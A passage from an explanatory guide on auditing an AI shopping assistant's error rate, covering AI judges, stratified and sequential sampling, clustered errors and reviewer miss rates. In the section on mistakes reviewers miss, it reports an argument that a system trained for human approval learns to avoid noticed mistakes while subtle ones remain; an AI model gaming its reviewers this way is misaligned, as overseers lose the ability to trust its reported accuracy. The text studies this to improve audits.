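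The correction fails if the judge misses some kinds of mistakes more often than others and the mix of mistakes changes. Suppose seven eighths of the wrong answers in the trial had mistakes visible in the answer itself, and the judge caught 90% of those. The rest were wrong only given the earlier conversation, and the judge caught 10% of those, so it caught 80% overall. Then an update to the shop's system makes the two kinds equally common. The judge now catches 50% of the wrong answers and flags 6.8% of all answers. The correction still uses 80%, so it gives an estimate of 2.4% when 4% of the answers are wrong.

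The misses in Singapore had such a pattern. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check that could block a release flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula can't recover the true rate. In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote 114 notes about problems with carts or order confirmations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked down brand voice in 113 of those cases, and the release check didn't use the scores.

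Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when the share of wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's rates depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when two models share one set of rates. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The auditor should therefore measure the judge's rates again for each new version of the system.

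### Choosing the answers to review

If 4% of the answers are wrong, the precision of the audit depends on how the auditor uses her 3,000 reviews:

| Use of the 3,000 reviews | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only to measure the judge's two rates, then correct its flags | ±1.1 |
| Uniform sample, ignoring the judge | ±0.7 |
| Uniform sample, adjusted for the judge's flags | ±0.6 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged answers | ±0.45 |

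Ignoring this judge is more precise than applying the correction. The correction makes sense mainly when experts have already labelled many similar answers.

The adjustment in the third row starts from the share of wrong answers in the expert sample and adds

λ · (flagged share in the batch − flagged share in the sample).

The best λ here is about 0.39. If 9% of the sampled answers happen to be flagged instead of 8%, the auditor lowers her estimate by 0.39 points. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts. Fiedler found this the most dependable of the methods compared, although it put Gemma's lead on the biology questions at about 15 points.

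The last row is stratified sampling. About 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the others, so flagged answers deserve more than their 8% share of the reviews. The best split is roughly 950 flagged answers and 2,050 unflagged ones. Suppose the experts find 380 wrong answers in the first group and 18 in the second. The estimate is

0.08 · 380/950 + 0.92 · 18/2,050 = 4.0%.

Dividing 398 by 3,000 without applying the weights gives an incorrect estimate of 13.3%. Reviewing only flagged answers would be worse, because it would miss a fifth of the wrong answers and every kind of mistake the judge can't recognise.

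Stratifying for one question makes the sample less useful for others. If the judge misses the dangerous answers, they are all in the group that the auditor samples more thinly. If she then finds none, there could still be up to about 1,340 of them, compared with about 1,000 for a uniform sample. A uniform sample is the better choice if she doesn't yet know which questions people will ask.

Risk-weighted sampling suits batches in which a few items matter far more than the rest. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), Shekhar, Xu and colleagues weight their picks by value, as the clerk could with her invoices, or by value times an AI system's estimate of how wrong each transaction is. They then divide each finding by the probability of the pick, as in importance sampling. In their simulations, weighting by value helped most when a few transactions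 held most of the money, and weighting by the AI scores helped further when the scores were accurate. But if the AI gives a badly wrong transaction a score near zero, the auditor will almost never pick it. When the scores are unproven, Shekhar and colleagues sample by value and use the scores only for an adjustment like the one above.

Targeting likely failures doesn't always find more of them. Li compared uniform sampling with a method that moved towards prompts on which the model had already failed. With the same budget, the second method found no more confirmed errors than uniform sampling, though the test had at most 18 tasks.

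### Several answers from one conversation

An auditor can save time by reviewing 150 long conversations with 20 answers each instead of 3,000 answers from separate conversations, because a reviewer who has just read a conversation can quickly judge all the answers in it. But mistakes in the same conversation tend to occur together, so the twentieth answer adds little information.

If n answers come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, they are worth about

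n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI systems mention, each prompt had 20 answers and ρ was 0.258, so 2,400 answers were worth only 407. At the same correlation, the auditor's 3,000 reviews would be worth 508, and the margin for a uniform sample would grow from ±0.7 to ±1.7 points. If opening a new conversation takes four times as long as judging one more answer, the best number per conversation is three or four.

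The correlation is hard to guess in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recalculated the standard errors of AI test scores to allow for related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. The effective sample size also depends on what the auditor is measuring. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were as informative as 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

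An auditor can account for both clustering and a judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects an AI judge's counts and calculates the margin of error by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. The weak point is the assumption that the judge's error rates, estimated from 164 pairs, hold for all 65,704.

Because the auditor draws answers one at a time, clusters of mistakes don't affect her estimate for this batch, but they do limit what she can say about the next batch. For example, if a single wrong sentence in the shop's returns policy caused 5,000 of the mistakes, next quarter's error rate depends on whether someone corrects that sentence, which she can't learn from a sample of past answers.

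### Mistakes that the reviewers miss too

So far we have assumed that the experts are always right. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors inserted into manuscripts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Answers about prices and returns are easier to check than manuscripts or teaching ratings, but even a moderate miss rate could change the verdict. If the experts catch 80% of the wrong answers and find errors in 4% of the answers they check, then 5% of those answers are wrong.

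The auditor uses the 500 spare reviews to check the experts. In about 400, a second expert checks every mistake the first one reports. This matters most for the unflagged answers, where a false-alarm rate of 1% would more than double the 18 mistakes found. The other 100 reviews are of answers in which the auditor has planted mistakes. If the experts catch 96 of those, her estimate rises from 4.0% to 4.2%, the margin from ±0.45 to ±0.5 percentage points, and the limit on dangerous answers from 1,340 to 1,400.

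Disagreements between the judge and the experts are also worth rechecking. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) re-examined 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges and found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 cases, the judge had detected a different mistake.

An audit that plants mistakes measures only how well reviewers catch mistakes of that kind. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training can widen this gap. A system trained for human approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes are ones people overlook.

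Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. At first, 8% of answers have an obvious mistake and 2% have a subtle one, so 10% are wrong and the reviewers flag 7.8%. Training on their verdicts then removes 95% of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones. Now 2.4% of answers are wrong, but the reviewers flag only 0.58%. The error rate appears to have fallen about thirteenfold when it has fallen about fourfold. Dividing 0.58% by the original detection rate of 78% gives an estimate of 0.7%, less than a third of the true error rate.

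Bowkis and colleagues write about AI agents that do safety research, where even experts often can't tell whether a conclusion is right. They argue from examples and don't measure the effect. The effect should be weaker for a shop's answers, which reviewers can compare with price lists and rules. The auditor can still look for it by comparing some approved answers with evidence that wasn't used in training, such as later complaints and returned goods.

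Adding reviewers helps less if they overlook the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the same formula as for conversations, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of these items also divided human annotators, but a test on a different kind of task gave a similar result, equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

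Pieces of evidence can share a weakness in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same unproven assumption. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, there is a 5% chance that all ten papers are worthless.

### When to stop

People watch audits as they run and are tempted to stop when the results look good. If an auditor runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

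A sequential test lets her check the result after every review. It works like a bet against the hypothesis she wants to rule out, which here is that at least 5% of the answers are wrong. With a uniform sample, she starts at M = 1, multiplies M by 0.97/0.95 for every right answer and by 0.03/0.05 for every wrong one, and passes the batch if M reaches 20.

If exactly 5% of the answers are wrong, the average factor is 0.95 × (0.97/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.03/0.05) = 1. M is then a martingale, meaning that on average it neither grows nor shrinks. If more answers are wrong, M tends to shrink. In both cases the average of M is at most 1 whenever she stops, so the probability that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she looks. This bound is called Ville's inequality.

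She fails the batch if M drops to 1/20, because 1/M, the matching bet against an error rate of 3% or less, has then reached 20. If 3% of the answers are wrong, the test takes about 560 reviews on average instead of 1,000. If none are wrong, it takes 144. If 4% are wrong, it takes about 900 on average and sometimes far more, so she also needs to set a maximum number of reviews.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) uses such a test to catch overcharging. Providers bill by the token, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model generated it as one, and the customer would see the same text.

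Their auditor has access to the model's token probabilities. For each answer, she estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number billed. The difference E averages zero for an honest provider. She then updates

M = (previous M) · (1 + λE)

and flags the provider once M passes 20. The weight λ must be small enough that M never becomes negative. For a small Llama model it was 0.07. If every bill were exactly two tokens too high, M would grow by 14% per answer and pass 20 after 23 answers. Real differences vary, so detection takes longer.

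In simulations with three open models, the test caught every type of overcharging tried, after fewer than about 70 answers. It flagged no honest provider in 150 audits per model, each up to 100 answers long. The auditor can also use old bills to catch a provider that stops cheating when the audit begins. A provider that cheats less and less over time is harder to detect, though it takes less money.

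Election auditors use the same kind of test to confirm a reported winner. *RiLACS* (2021) builds such audits from confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results. To construct a confidence sequence, the auditor bets against every possible rate and keeps the rates for which M is still below 20. The test also allows auditors to draw ballots in a few large rounds, which they prefer in practice to drawing one at a time, as *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) notes.

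The shop's auditor fixes her sample at 3,000 because the shop wants a precise rate as well as a verdict, and a confidence interval that stays valid however often she checks the results would be wider. To monitor next quarter's answers as they come in, she would use the sequential test.

### What the report must state

Someone who wasn't there should be able to check the result. The auditor's report needs:

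- the dates and number of the answers, the hash of the frozen file and the source of the random numbers;
- the definition of a wrong answer and the thresholds, with the date on which she fixed them;
- the sampling method, the weights, and the number of conversations as well as answers;
- the number of missing records and how she counted them;
- who or what judged the answers, with measured detection and false-alarm rates;
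- the estimate, its margin, and which uncertainties the margin includes;
- the stopping rule and the number of times she looked at the results.

The definition and the sampling method belong there because, as Kaur points out, changing either can change the measured failure rate even if the model stays the same.

Her verdict could read: "We estimate that 4.2% of the million answers sent last quarter were wrong by the attached definition (95% interval: 3.7% to 4.7%). This is below the agreed limit of 5%. We adjusted the estimate for mistakes our reviewers missed, assuming they miss real mistakes as often as planted ones. We found no dangerous answers, but the batch could contain up to about 1,400."

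The audit doesn't support the claim the shop might prefer to make: "An independent audit has confirmed that our AI assistant is 96% accurate and safe to use." The sample came from last quarter's answers, so it doesn't show how the assistant will perform after its next update. The batch could also contain as many as 1,400 dangerous answers, so the audit doesn't show that the assistant is safe.
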